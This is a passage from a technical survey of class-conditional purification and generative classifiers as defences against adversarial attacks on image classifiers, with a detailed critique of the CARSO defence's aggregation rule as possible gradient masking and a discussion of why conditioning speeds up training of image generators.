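An adaptive attack on PuVAE looks straightforward. The encoder and decoder are ordinary networks, and only the choice of the closest class has no useful gradient. An attacker can get around that choice by picking a wrong class t and minimising

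D(x′, x̂_t) − min_{i≠t} D(x′, x̂_i),

where x̂_i is the reconstruction for class i and D is the root mean square error. As soon as this difference is negative, PuVAE selects class t.

### When the wrong class gives the closest reconstruction

The purifier then outputs a clean image of the wrong class. The classifier cannot correct the mistake, because training has made x̂_t easy to recognise as class t. An unconditional autoencoder might have returned a blurred image that kept some features of the right class.

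How easily can an attacker cause this? Suppose, for simplicity, that the reconstruction a for the correct class and the reconstruction b for a wrong class stay the same when the input changes. Then

‖x + δ − a‖² − ‖x + δ − b‖² = ‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² + 2δ · (b − a).

The perturbation appears only in the last term, which is linear, so choosing the closer of two fixed reconstructions is a linear classifier. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move its score by up to 2ε‖b − a‖₁.

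Suppose the input matches a exactly, and b differs from a by d in each of n values. The difference in squared error starts at −nd² and the attacker can add up to 2εnd, so the attack succeeds if ε > d/2. Where two handwritten digits differ, one usually has ink and the other blank paper, so d is close to 1 and the attacker would need a budget of about 0.5, more than the usual 0.3. Two blurry reconstructions of a colour photograph might differ by only 0.05 per value, and then the usual 8/255, or 0.031, is enough. Real reconstructions also change with the input, which the attacker can exploit.

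### Classifying by reconstruction

PuVAE's purifier already classifies the input when it chooses the closest class. The final classifier should mostly repeat that label, since the VAE's training rewarded reconstructions that a similar classifier would recognise. The system may therefore not need a separate classifier.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, left it out, arguing that a classifier behind a purifier is as vulnerable as before. Their model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has one VAE for each digit, trained only on images of that digit. For each class y, it computes

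ℓ_y(x) = max_z [log p_y(x|z) − KL(N(z, σ_q) ‖ N(0, 1))],

where σ_q is a fixed spread for the code. The class with the highest score wins. Schott and colleagues use the encoders only in training, since an encoder is itself a network that an attacker can fool. At test time, the model tries 8,000 random codes per class and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

The next table gives MNIST accuracy under the most effective of many attacks for each image. "Rounding" means first setting each pixel to black or white.

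| Model | L2, ε = 1.5 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS did far better than the adversarially trained network against L2 and L0 attacks, which that network was not trained to resist. ABS's robustness to L∞ attacks came mostly from rounding, which alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy under those attacks from 0% to 64%. The examples that fooled ABS often looked like something between two digits.

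Schott and colleagues also derived a guarantee for L2 perturbations. After a perturbation δ of length ε, the best code z* for the clean image is still available, so the correct class can't score lower than that code does:

ℓ_y(x + δ) ≥ ℓ_y(x) − (ε/σ²)‖G_y(z*) − x‖ − ε²/(2σ²).

Here G_y(z*) is the decoded image and σ is the fixed width of the decoder's output distribution. A similar bound limits how much any other class can gain, and together the two bounds give a distance within which the label cannot change. This distance averaged 0.69 on MNIST, while the median distance of the smallest successful attack was 2.3. The guarantee depends on the search finding the best code, which Schott and colleagues consider likely in such a small latent space but do not prove.

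The true robustness could lie anywhere between those two distances. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search prevents ordinary gradient computation, which may have given ABS an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used attacks that need no gradients and designed one that moves the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. The model also scales badly, reaching only 54% clean accuracy in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment.

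*Image Decomposition and Classification Through a Generative Model* (Yao, Regan and colleagues, 2019) uses a single conditional VAE whose decoder has one part per class. The system estimates the label and the latent code together, starting with label values between 0 and 1 and adjusting both until the decoder's output matches the input. A penalty on the sum of the label values discourages reconstructing one digit as a mixture of several.

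On MNIST, accuracy was 95% without an attack and 82% under a one-step gradient attack at ε = 0.4. Accuracy under attack was higher at ε = 0.2 (91%) than at ε = 0.1 (87%), a sign that the attack was not finding the worst perturbations. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 24.6% at ε = 0.3. Yao and colleagues left PGD attacks and CIFAR-10 for later work.

### Later tests of these classifiers

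*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) introduced another design of this kind, the deep Bayes classifier, and concluded that it was more robust than ordinary networks. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a class-conditional encoder samples several codes for each class. One decoder rebuilds the image from each code and another predicts the label. Each class's score combines the reconstruction error, the label error and two terms for how probable the code is.

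Tramèr and colleagues compared these four terms and found that only the label error mattered, because the others, including the reconstruction error, varied little from class to class. They therefore ran PGD on the label error alone, averaging over 100 codes, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In practice, the classifier had relied on a conventional label predictor, although it was supposed to check whether the image looked right for its class. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on ABS, which has no such predictor.

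Fetaya and colleagues looked for a more general explanation. They mostly used flow models, which compute the likelihood of an image exactly, and classified each image by the label that made it most likely. A model trained only for likelihood reached 96.9% clean accuracy on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss and changing the model's design raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 84.0%.

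Even then, the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image hardly changed when the model was given the wrong label. A ten-class model can assign 99.999% probability to the right class when the image's log-likelihood is about 20 bits higher under that class than under the others. Log-likelihoods vary by far more than that from one image to another, so an image with the wrong label doesn't stand out.

Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the blends quickly became unlikely under the model, and every blend passed as a real image for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, all the blends passed, and their average likelihood was higher than that of the real images. An attack that starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original, while avoiding detection, succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

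To find the cause, they pasted MNIST digits onto backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of these correctly, but it again assigned blends a higher likelihood than real images. The difficulty thus comes from detail unrelated to the class. The label determines most of the pixels in a plain digit, but it doesn't determine the pose or background in a photograph of a cat. The same difficulty probably affects PuVAE, which compares reconstructions over the whole image, and would help explain its low accuracy on CIFAR-10.

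### Capsule reconstructions as a detector

The classifier's prediction is a poor condition for repairing an image, but it can help detect an attack. If the classifier labels a perturbed image of a 6 as a 1, a reconstruction of the image as a 1 should look wrong.

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) applies this idea to capsule networks, in which groups of neurons called capsules output vectors. The final layer has one capsule per class, and each capsule's vector indicates whether the class is present and what this example of it looks like. A reconstruction network receives these vectors with all but the predicted class's set to zero. As in MagNet, the method flags an input as adversarial when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, here set to reject 5% of clean validation images.

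A network that can detect adversarial images this way may not be able to purify them. Frosst and colleagues reconstructed FGSM-attacked digits from each class capsule in turn, and none of the reconstructions resembled the input, including the one from the correct class's capsule.

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the detector against an attacker who knows about it. Each step of their "reconstructive" PGD attack first makes the classifier's answer worse and then lowers the reconstruction error. They also built two conventional networks for comparison, one that reconstructs from the neurons assigned to the predicted class and one that reconstructs from the whole layer. The table gives the share of all attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. SVHN contains photographs of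 house numbers.

| Attack | Capsule network | Conventional, predicted class only | Conventional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 19% | 28% | 63% |
| MNIST, reconstructive PGD, targeted | 33.7% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, reconstructive PGD, untargeted | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| SVHN, reconstructive PGD, targeted | 79.2% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

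Conditioning helped a great deal against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Against the reconstructive attack, however, it gave the conventional network almost no advantage, and in the untargeted MNIST test it made detection worse. Qin and colleagues conclude that class information improves robustness. The evidence for this is much weaker in conventional networks than in their capsule results on CIFAR-10, where a network that reconstructed from the winning capsule missed fewer attacks than one that used all the capsules.

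Both capsule papers also report that many successful attacks on the capsule network produced images that resembled the target class. On SVHN, with a budget of 25/255, several digits that the attacker had turned into "0" looked like zeros. Frosst and colleagues argue that such images are no longer adversarial, because a person would give the same answer as the network. If so, the undetected rates overstate the failures, and a class-conditional purifier that redrew such an image as a clean zero would be working correctly.

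The argument relies on randomly chosen examples and the word "many" rather than a measurement. To settle it, people would have to label the attacked images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes such a test on MNIST, in which 40 people labelled altered digits. A model, including the rounding version of ABS, is counted as correct only if it agrees with the label people give the altered digit.

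### Separating class information from the rest

A label can also shape a purifier without being an input to it. In *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues split each image x into a VAE's reconstruction G(x) and the remainder x − G(x). They train the VAE to reproduce the image while a classifier learns to predict the label from the remainder alone, so the details that matter most for classification tend to end up in the remainder. When they attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier with PGD, the remainder changed by an average L2 distance of 41.0 and G(x) by only 16.6, so they trained a new classifier on G(x). On CIFAR-10 it kept 77% to 78% accuracy under PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but these "grey-box" attacks targeted the ordinary classifier and ignored the VAE. The perturbation had landed in the remainder because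 the ordinary classifier relied on information there. Yang, Zhou and colleagues recognise that an attacker who knows the full system will distort G(x) instead. They added adversarial training to counter this, and accuracy under a white-box L∞ attack was 40.5%, compared with 49.0% for a conventional adversarially trained classifier. Their system did better on average against types of attack not used in its training, with 51.4% accuracy against 27.2%.

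## Reconstruction conditioned on the classifier's activations

The classifier's predicted label is a poor condition for repairing an attacked image, because the attack may have changed that label. The classifier's activations, the numbers each layer computes from the image, are available for any input, attacked or not. *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi, 2025) uses these activations as the condition. Its system, CARSO (Counter-Adversarial Recall of Synthetic Observations), has a much higher published robust accuracy than the classifier it protects. Almost all of that robustness depends on the formula that combines CARSO's eight predictions into one, and there are good reasons to suspect that the formula masks gradients.

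### How CARSO works

The preprint, *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023), describes the design in full. CARSO uses the same classifier twice, with a conditional VAE in between. The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, a common network for small images, with weights that other researchers had already trained adversarially. CARSO classifies an image as follows:

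1. It runs the image through the classifier and records the activations of 26 layers.
2. Small convolutional networks, one for each recorded layer, compress these activations. A further layer reduces them all to a list of 512 numbers, which is the condition c.
3. It draws eight random latent codes from a standard normal distribution. The decoder turns each code, together with c, into a reconstruction.
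4. The classifier computes its raw class scores, or logits, for each of the eight reconstructions.
5. An aggregation rule combines the eight sets of logits into one prediction.

During training, the VAE's encoder produces the latent code, a list of 128 numbers. At test time, random codes replace it, so Ballarin and colleagues discard the part of the encoder that processes the image but keep the networks that compress the activations.

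Without that part of the encoder, the attacked image can influence the reconstructions only through the activations. This removes one route for the perturbation, since an ordinary VAE's encoder can copy part of the perturbation into the latent code. But the activations are computed from the attacked pixels, and the early layers of a convolutional network usually preserve a lot of detail. All eight reconstructions also share c, so an attacker who can steer c can steer all of them at once.

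Random codes contain no information about the image, so everything specific to it has to come from c. Ballarin and colleagues observed a modest increase in reconstruction error on clean images, which may reduce clean accuracy. They attribute the increase to the known limits of VAEs and accepted it because the decoder is exactly differentiable. An attacker can therefore compute gradients through the full system without BPDA, and needs only EoT to handle the random codes. A diffusion model might produce better images, but its robustness is harder to test.

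### Why activations might help

A successful attack makes a small change in the input grow into a large change in the output. Ballarin and colleagues speculate that a record of the classifier's activations describes this growth better than the input alone does, and that a network can learn to map this record back to a clean image. Liao and colleagues had measured the same growth in their denoising experiments.

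The classifier computes its activations deterministically from the image, so they can't add information, only make the relevant information easier to use. A purifier trained on attacks against the classifier may recognise the pattern these attacks leave in the activations and undo it. But an attacker who knows about the purifier can instead look for a perturbation that makes the activations resemble those of a clean image from another class. If they find one, nothing would lead the decoder to reconstruct an image of the correct class.

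The argument is therefore a reason to expect good results under oblivious attacks, but it provides little evidence about adaptive attacks, because the purifier never trains on attacks against the full system.

### Training on clean and attacked images together

The purifier's training batches mix clean images with images attacked at a budget of 8/255 or 4/255. At each budget, half of the attacked images are made with FGSM and half with 40-step PGD. The target is always the clean image. Ballarin and colleagues attacked half of each batch for CIFAR-10, 15% for CIFAR-100 and 1% for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

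Preliminary tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST led to this mixture. Training on PGD examples alone gave poor accuracy on clean images, perhaps because the VAE had never been trained to reconstruct them. The purifier also remained vulnerable to FGSM at the same budget, and to both attacks at smaller budgets. Adding the missing kinds of images helped only when every batch contained all of them. When each batch contained a single type and strength of attack, robust accuracy was still lower.

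These tests used one reconstruction per image and attacks computed against the classifier alone. Ballarin and colleagues used the tests to tune the training procedure and didn't present them as evidence of robustness. The tests do show that the purifier learned corrections for particular attacks, since a perturbation half as large could still get past it.

### The published results

The main results use ε = 8/255. Ballarin and colleagues tested the classifier alone with standard AutoAttack, and CARSO with the AutoAttack version for randomised defences, which runs two forms of PGD for 100 steps each and averages the gradient over 20 random runs at every step.

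| Dataset | Clean accuracy, classifier alone → CARSO | Robust accuracy, classifier alone → CARSO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% → 86.86% | 67.73% → 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% → 68.06% | 39.18% → 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% → 56.32% | 31.30% → 53.56% |

For comparison, the best adversarially trained classifiers that Ballarin and colleagues list score 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The best diffusion purifier in their comparison scores 66.41% on CIFAR-10 under a suitable attack.

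On CIFAR-100, the attack lowers the classifier's accuracy by almost 35 percentage points but CARSO's by only 1.4, which is surprisingly little. On TinyImageNet, CARSO's accuracy falls by 2.8 points, although only about ten images in each training batch of 1,024 had been attacked. The drop is much larger on CIFAR-10 (10.7 points), even though it is the easiest of the three datasets and the one where the purifier trained on the largest share of attacked images. The datasets differ in other ways too, but if the robustness came from learning to undo attacks, one would expect smaller drops where the purifier trained on more attacked images.

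Ballarin and colleagues also replaced the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one, either only to extract the activations or also to classify the reconstructions.

| Classifier for activations | Classifier for reconstructions | CIFAR-10, clean → attacked | CIFAR-100, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 86.86% → 76.13% | 68.06% → 66.65% |
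| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 88.92% → 79.75% | 68.76% → 67.16% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14% → 70.70% | 43.95% → 40.32% |

With ordinary classifiers in both roles, CARSO still scored 70.70% on CIFAR-10 under attack, at a budget where an ordinary classifier alone would score close to 0%. The VAE in this version had trained only on attacks against the classifier, so no part of the system had trained against an attacker who knew about the purifier. Liao and colleagues' denoiser was trained in much the same way, and its accuracy dropped to 0% when Athalye and Carlini attacked the full system.

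In another test by Ballarin and colleagues, adversarially training the classifier also did not improve CARSO's robust accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier scored 60.75% on its own under attack, and CARSO's robust accuracy with it was 70.70%, the same as without adversarial training. Clean accuracy was higher, at 81.52%.

### The aggregation rule

Write l_i^α for the logit of class i on reconstruction α. CARSO's probability for class i is

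P_i = (1/Z) ∏_α exp(exp(l_i^α)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying exponentials is the same as adding their exponents, so an equivalent form is

S_i = Σ_α exp(l_i^α), and P_i = exp(S_i) / Σ_j exp(S_j).

This is an ordinary softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, except that its inputs are sums of logits that have already been exponentiated. Ballarin and colleagues compared this rule with three common ones:

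| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, clean → attacked | CIFAR-100, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CARSO's rule | 86.86% → 76.13% | 68.06% → 66.65% |
| Average of the logits | 86.88% → 0.86% | 68.08% → 4.36% |
| Average of the probabilities | 86.88% → 0.92% | 68.07% → 4.39% |
| Majority vote | 86.91% → 86.02% | 68.05% → 66.98% |

The choice of rule makes almost no difference to clean accuracy, but the system has almost no robustness with either form of averaging. With averaged logits on CIFAR-10, it classifies 0.86% of attacked images correctly, compared with 67.73% for the classifier without a purifier. The reconstruction step therefore makes the system much easier to attack, as Gu and Rigazio found with their autoencoder in 2014.

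Ballarin and colleagues argue that conditioning on activations avoids the usual weakness of placing a purifier in front of a classifier, but the averaging results contradict this. Within the usual perturbation budget, an attacker can change nearly every CIFAR-10 image so that averaging over its eight reconstructions gives the wrong class. Even if CARSO's full robust accuracy is genuine, it comes from how the system combines predictions, because the reconstructions do not remove the adversarial effect.

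Majority voting is not differentiable, and more than 99% of the gradients that AutoAttack computed for it were zero or invalid. Ballarin and colleagues rightly dismiss the two robust accuracies measured under majority voting as products of gradient masking. The CIFAR-100 figure is still a useful baseline for how much damage AutoAttack does with hardly any usable gradients. On that dataset, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 1.1 points under majority voting and by 1.4 points under CARSO's rule.

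### Does the rule protect the correct label?

Ballarin and colleagues explain the rule as a defence against an attacker who concentrates on a few of the reconstructions. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 3 on all eight reconstructions and a wrong class has a logit of 0. If the attacker lowers the correct logit to −30 on one reconstruction, the average logit for the correct class falls to about −1.1 and the wrong class wins. Under CARSO's rule, that reconstruction can at most stop contributing to the correct class's sum, which is still about 141, against 8 for the wrong class.

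The rule is much weaker if the attacker raises a logit instead. Starting again from 3 and 0, raising the wrong class's logit on one reconstruction to just above 5 gives that class the larger sum. With averaging, the attacker would have to raise it above 24. Ballarin and colleagues acknowledge that a logit can grow without limit but expect the larger Z to counteract this. However, Z is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class wins. The outer exponential can't either, because the class with the largest S_i always has the largest P_i.

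An attacker would also struggle to target a single reconstruction, because CARSO draws new random codes each time. A reliable perturbation has to work through the shared condition c and affect most reconstructions. Ballarin and colleagues call for a thorough investigation of how the rule improves the defence.

### How the rule can mask gradients

Another possible explanation is that CARSO's rule makes adversarial examples harder to find without making them much rarer. This is an inference from the formula and the ablation results, since no independent re-evaluation appears to have been published.

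PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log P_y, where y is the correct class. For CARSO's rule, the derivative with respect to one logit is

(P_i − 1[i = y]) · exp(l_i^α),

where 1[i = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first factor approaches zero for every class as P_y approaches 1.

With two classes and logits of 3 and 0 on all eight reconstructions, the sums of exponentials are 8e³ ≈ 160.7 and 8. The probability of the wrong class is then about e^−152.7, or roughly 10^−66. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the correct class's probability as exactly 1. Every derivative is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. If the system averaged the logits instead, the wrong class would have a probability of 4.7% and the gradient would be usable.

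A lead of 3 is not unusual for a classifier, and in this example 2.7 would be enough to make the gradient vanish. But the result also depends on the absolute level of the logits. If they were 0 and −3, the classifier's probabilities would be the same as before, but CARSO's probability for the wrong class would be about 0.05%, and the gradient would not vanish. Ordinary training doesn't fix this level, so we can't tell from the formula alone how often CARSO's gradients vanish.

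Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, give a saturated softmax as an example of gradient masking, because it can reduce both the loss and the gradient to zero. CARSO's rule saturates much sooner than an ordinary softmax because it exponentiates the logits twice.

A nonzero gradient can also be misleading, because one of EoT's 20 runs can dominate the average. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 on all eight reconstructions in one run and 1.9 on all eight in another, and the wrong class's logit is 0 in both. Under CARSO's rule, the second run's gradient counts about 280 times as much as the first's. With averaged logits, it would count about 9% more. The average over 20 runs may therefore be little better than the gradient from a single run.

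### Which numbers the attack receives

AutoAttack's other form of PGD uses its scale-independent loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides one difference between class scores by another and is less prone to saturation. Whether it helps against CARSO depends on what the system passes to the attack:

- If AutoAttack receives the sums S_i, the cross-entropy attack can saturate, but the ratio attack still has a usable gradient.
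- The same is true if it receives log P_i, provided that the program computes it directly from the sums.
- If it receives the probabilities P_i, both attacks can fail. Once the probabilities have rounded to 1 and 0, neither loss has a gradient.

The published result would be more convincing in the first two cases than in the third. The aggregation formula defines the probabilities P_i but doesn't specify which quantity the program passes to AutoAttack.

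### The checks that Ballarin and colleagues made

They point out that every step of CARSO is differentiable, which rules out the kind of masking that defeated the test of majority voting. Other kinds of masking are still possible. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a fully differentiable denoising network in front of a classifier and trained the denoiser for one epoch or less at a very low learning rate. On CIFAR-10, one such system had 91% clean accuracy and 88% accuracy under 50-step PGD. A BPDA attack that treated the denoiser as the identity reduced its accuracy to 0%.

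AutoAttack's built-in checks found no problem with CARSO, though they flagged nearly all the gradients under majority voting. This is the best published evidence against complete saturation, because the checks should also have flagged CARSO's gradients if they had been exactly zero on most images. The checks would be less likely to detect gradients that were tiny or dominated by one random run.

Ballarin and colleagues also ran PGD with EoT on CIFAR-10, using 200 steps and 20 random runs per step. CARSO kept 76.89% accuracy, slightly more than under AutoAttack. But this attack also uses the cross-entropy loss on the combined prediction, so it has the same potential weakness.

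For their last check, Ballarin and colleagues raised the budget to ε = 0.95, which lets the attacker change almost every pixel to almost any value. Accuracy fell below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1% on CIFAR-100 and to about 0% on TinyImageNet. They had required only that it fall below random guessing, which is 10% for CIFAR-10.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on classifiers that read voting ballots, applies the stricter standard from Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, that an unlimited attack should leave 0% accuracy. CARSO's CIFAR-10 figure is only an upper limit, so it may or may not meet this standard. Even 0% would provide limited reassurance, because at such a large budget almost any big change can destroy the original image. An attack that tries many changes and keeps one that works can push accuracy below chance without useful gradients. A curve of accuracy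 at budgets between 8/255 and 0.95 would be more informative.

The attacks on CARSO also didn't include a black-box attack. Boytsov and colleagues note that AutoAttack's version for randomised defences uses only gradient-based attacks, while the standard version includes the black-box Square Attack. CARSO's 76.13% therefore comes from a smaller set of attacks than the classifier's 67.73%.

Adding Square Attack would be worthwhile but might not be conclusive. It reduced one of Boytsov and colleagues' single models from 91% accuracy to 1%, but was much less effective against their systems that chose at random among three models with denoisers. One such system, with adversarially trained classifiers, kept 90.8% accuracy after both the gradient attacks and Square Attack, but adversarial examples computed against the classifiers without the denoisers reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

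### The missing transfer test

The ablation results suggest a more direct test. Ballarin and colleagues' attack reduces CARSO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.86% when the system averages logits. An evaluator could save the attacked images, run them through CARSO with its original rule, and measure how many are still misclassified.

If the classifier gives the same wrong class the highest logit on all eight reconstructions, both rules choose that class. It has the highest average logit and, since exponentiation preserves order, the largest S_i. CARSO's rule can therefore correct an error made by averaging logits only if the top class differs between reconstructions.

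Under CARSO's rule, one reconstruction that favours the correct class can outweigh seven that favour the wrong one. Suppose that seven reconstructions each give the wrong class a logit of 2 and the correct class a logit of 0, while the eighth gives them 0 and 6. The wrong class has the higher average logit, 1.75 against 0.75, but the correct class has the larger sum of exponentials, about 410 against 53, so CARSO predicts the correct class.

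If the published 76.13% were CARSO's true robust accuracy, the saved images would leave the averaging system correct on 0.86% of the test set and CARSO correct on at least 76.13%. The two rules would then have to disagree on at least 75% of the test images, with CARSO's rule choosing the correct class. On clean images, the accuracies of all four rules differ by no more than 0.05 percentage points, which suggests that the reconstructions seldom disagree enough for the choice of rule to matter. An attack could make them disagree more often, but it would be surprising if it did so on three quarters of the test set and nearly always in favour of the correct class.

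Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on another defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", which makes predictions from several layers of a network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts the highest scores and then takes a middle-ranking value for each class. Replacing it with a simple average made the system much easier to attack. This could mean either that CrossMax provided all the robustness or that it masked gradients. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues transferred the attacked images to the original system. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255. From the second PGD row onwards, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

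| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the original system | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaging version, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more random runs and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The transferred images worked better than images optimised directly against the original system, so much of the apparent robustness had come from gradient masking. CARSO uses a different rule, so its result could be different, but its published figures don't show whether its robustness is real or also due to gradient masking. The same transfer test could show which.

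An evaluator could also attack CARSO's original rule through a better-behaved loss. CARSO prefers a wrong class t to the correct class y whenever log S_t is greater than log S_y, so the attack can maximise

log S_t − log S_y.

The derivative of log S_i with respect to l_i^α is exp(l_i^α)/S_i. For each class, these eight derivatives add up to 1, so they can't all vanish. If a class has the same logit on every reconstruction, each derivative is 1/8, as with averaging. This attack targets the rule CARSO uses, so it doesn't depend on transfer.

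Neither test appears in the published work on CARSO. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, doesn't supply the missing results because, as Boytsov and colleagues note, it does not accept randomised models. But Ballarin and colleagues provide trained models in *Code for the paper "CARSO"* (2023), so an evaluator wouldn't need to train the system again.

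Evaluators should use fresh random codes for the final classification and repeat it several times, since an image that fools one set of eight reconstructions may not fool the next. They should also check that the saved perturbations stay within the budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected the first version of their evaluation after a bug allowed larger changes. In the corrected version, one program saves the attacked images and a separate one tests them against the original defence.

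## Why side information can shorten training

A purifier that receives side information has less left to learn, so it may need less training to reach a given quality, whether or not the conditioning improves robustness. Experiments on image generators support this, but the usual explanation relies on a step that does not follow from information theory. CARSO's published training times do not test whether conditioning shortens training.

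### The argument from entropy

The entropy H(X) of an image X is the average number of bits it takes to specify the image. H(X|C) is the average number still needed by someone who already knows the condition C. The argument goes like this:

1. The decoder can take part of the image's content from the condition, so the latent code only has to carry the rest.
2. The remaining uncertainty H(X|C) is at most H(X).
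3. A target with less uncertainty takes fewer training updates, or a smaller network, to learn.

Premise 1 depends on the decoder learning to use the condition, which does not always happen. Premise 2 is a theorem, but it holds only on average over conditions, so a single very varied class can have higher entropy than the whole dataset.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Suppose the condition is an encrypted copy of the image, always made with the same secret key. The copy determines the image completely, so H(X|C) is zero. But a decoder would have to break the cipher to benefit from the copy, so in practice the decoder would learn no faster than one with no condition. The inequality concerns only how much is still unknown about the image, and how easily a network can learn to use the condition is an empirical matter.

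### An example with two clusters

Suppose the data are single numbers instead of images. Half belong to a class with mean +3 and half to a class with mean −3, and each class has variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the total variance is 3² + 1 = 10.

A decoder given the class label only has to learn two numbers, the class means, to reduce its expected squared error to 1. Without the label, a decoder that has learned only the overall mean has an expected squared error of 10. Reducing that error further requires the encoder to learn to represent the class in the latent code and the decoder to learn to use it.

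The label also shortens the code. For an average squared error of 0.5, an ideal code needs ½ log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5 bit per value when the decoder has the label. Without the label, it needs at most 1.5 bits per value, one for the class and half a bit for the position within it.

The benefit depends on the label being right. If the decoder receives the wrong label, it outputs −3 for a value near +3, and the expected squared error is 6² + 1 = 37.

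| What the decoder outputs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The overall mean, 0 | 10 |
| The mean of the correct class | 1 |
| The mean of the wrong class | 37 |

If the label is wrong with probability p, the error is 1 + 36p. A classifier that mislabels 5% of clean inputs raises the error only to 2.8, so the label still helps a lot. But when p exceeds one quarter, the error exceeds 10 and the decoder would do better without the label. A successful attack on the classifier makes p equal to 1, which raises the error to 37.

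### Conditional image generators

Researchers have compared training with and without a condition most carefully in image generation. They usually measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the distance between the statistics of generated and real images in a recognition network's feature space, so a lower FID is better.

In *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) trained diffusion models of the same design with and without a condition. Class labels improved the FID from 2.72 to 2.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 6.44 to 3.08 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Human labels were not essential, since using cluster numbers as the condition gave an FID of 2.23 on CIFAR-10 and 3.94 on ImageNet. Bao and colleagues made these clusters by grouping images by their features in a network trained without labels.

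Bao and colleagues prove that conditioning helps if, for any setting of the main network's weights, the model can fit each class more closely than the whole dataset by adjusting only the small input that represents the condition. Under mild further assumptions, the best conditional model is then better than the best unconditional one. They admit that the closer fit to each class is generally hard to verify in practice. They can verify it in a simple case close to the example above, where data from several normal distributions are modelled either by a single normal distribution or by one per cluster.

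The proof assumes unlimited data and compares the best models that training could find, so it doesn't show how long training takes to find them. The experiments don't measure this time either, because Bao and colleagues tested each model every 50,000 steps and reported its best result.

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2024) measured training speed in *Rethinking cluster-conditioned diffusion models for label-free image synthesis* by counting the training images a model had processed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a model conditioned on clusters performed better after 40 million images than the unconditional model did after 200 million, a fivefold reduction. On FFHQ-64, a dataset of small face photographs, the reduction was 3.3-fold.

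The entropy argument alone can't explain a saving of this size. The CIFAR-10 model used 100 clusters, so the condition carried at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, out of the roughly 10,000 that Fetaya and colleagues' models needed for an image. If training time fell in proportion to entropy, the saving would be less than 0.1%. The cluster number presumably helps because it specifies what kind of image to produce, which affects nearly every pixel.

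More information can also make the result worse. Adaloglou and colleagues tried conditioning on the full list of features from which they had computed the clusters. The features determine the cluster, so they contain at least as much information about the image as the cluster does. The table gives the FID after 200 million training images.

| Condition | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FFHQ-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
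| None | 2.07 | 3.41 | 2.53 |
| Class label | 1.81 | 2.21 | – |
| Cluster number (k-means) | 1.69 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Full features | 2.21 | 2.25 | 1.77 |

Conditioning on the full features gave the best result on the faces, but a worse result than no condition on CIFAR-10. This matters for CARSO because its condition is much closer to a full list of features than to a cluster number.

The number of groups the condition divided the images into mattered more than how those groups were made. With 100 groups on CIFAR-100 and half as much training, human labels, k-means clusters and labels guessed by another network all gave an FID of 2.41 or 2.42. Human labels with only 20 groups gave a worse FID of 3.10. But when the clusters were very fine, the generated images moved away from the training data.

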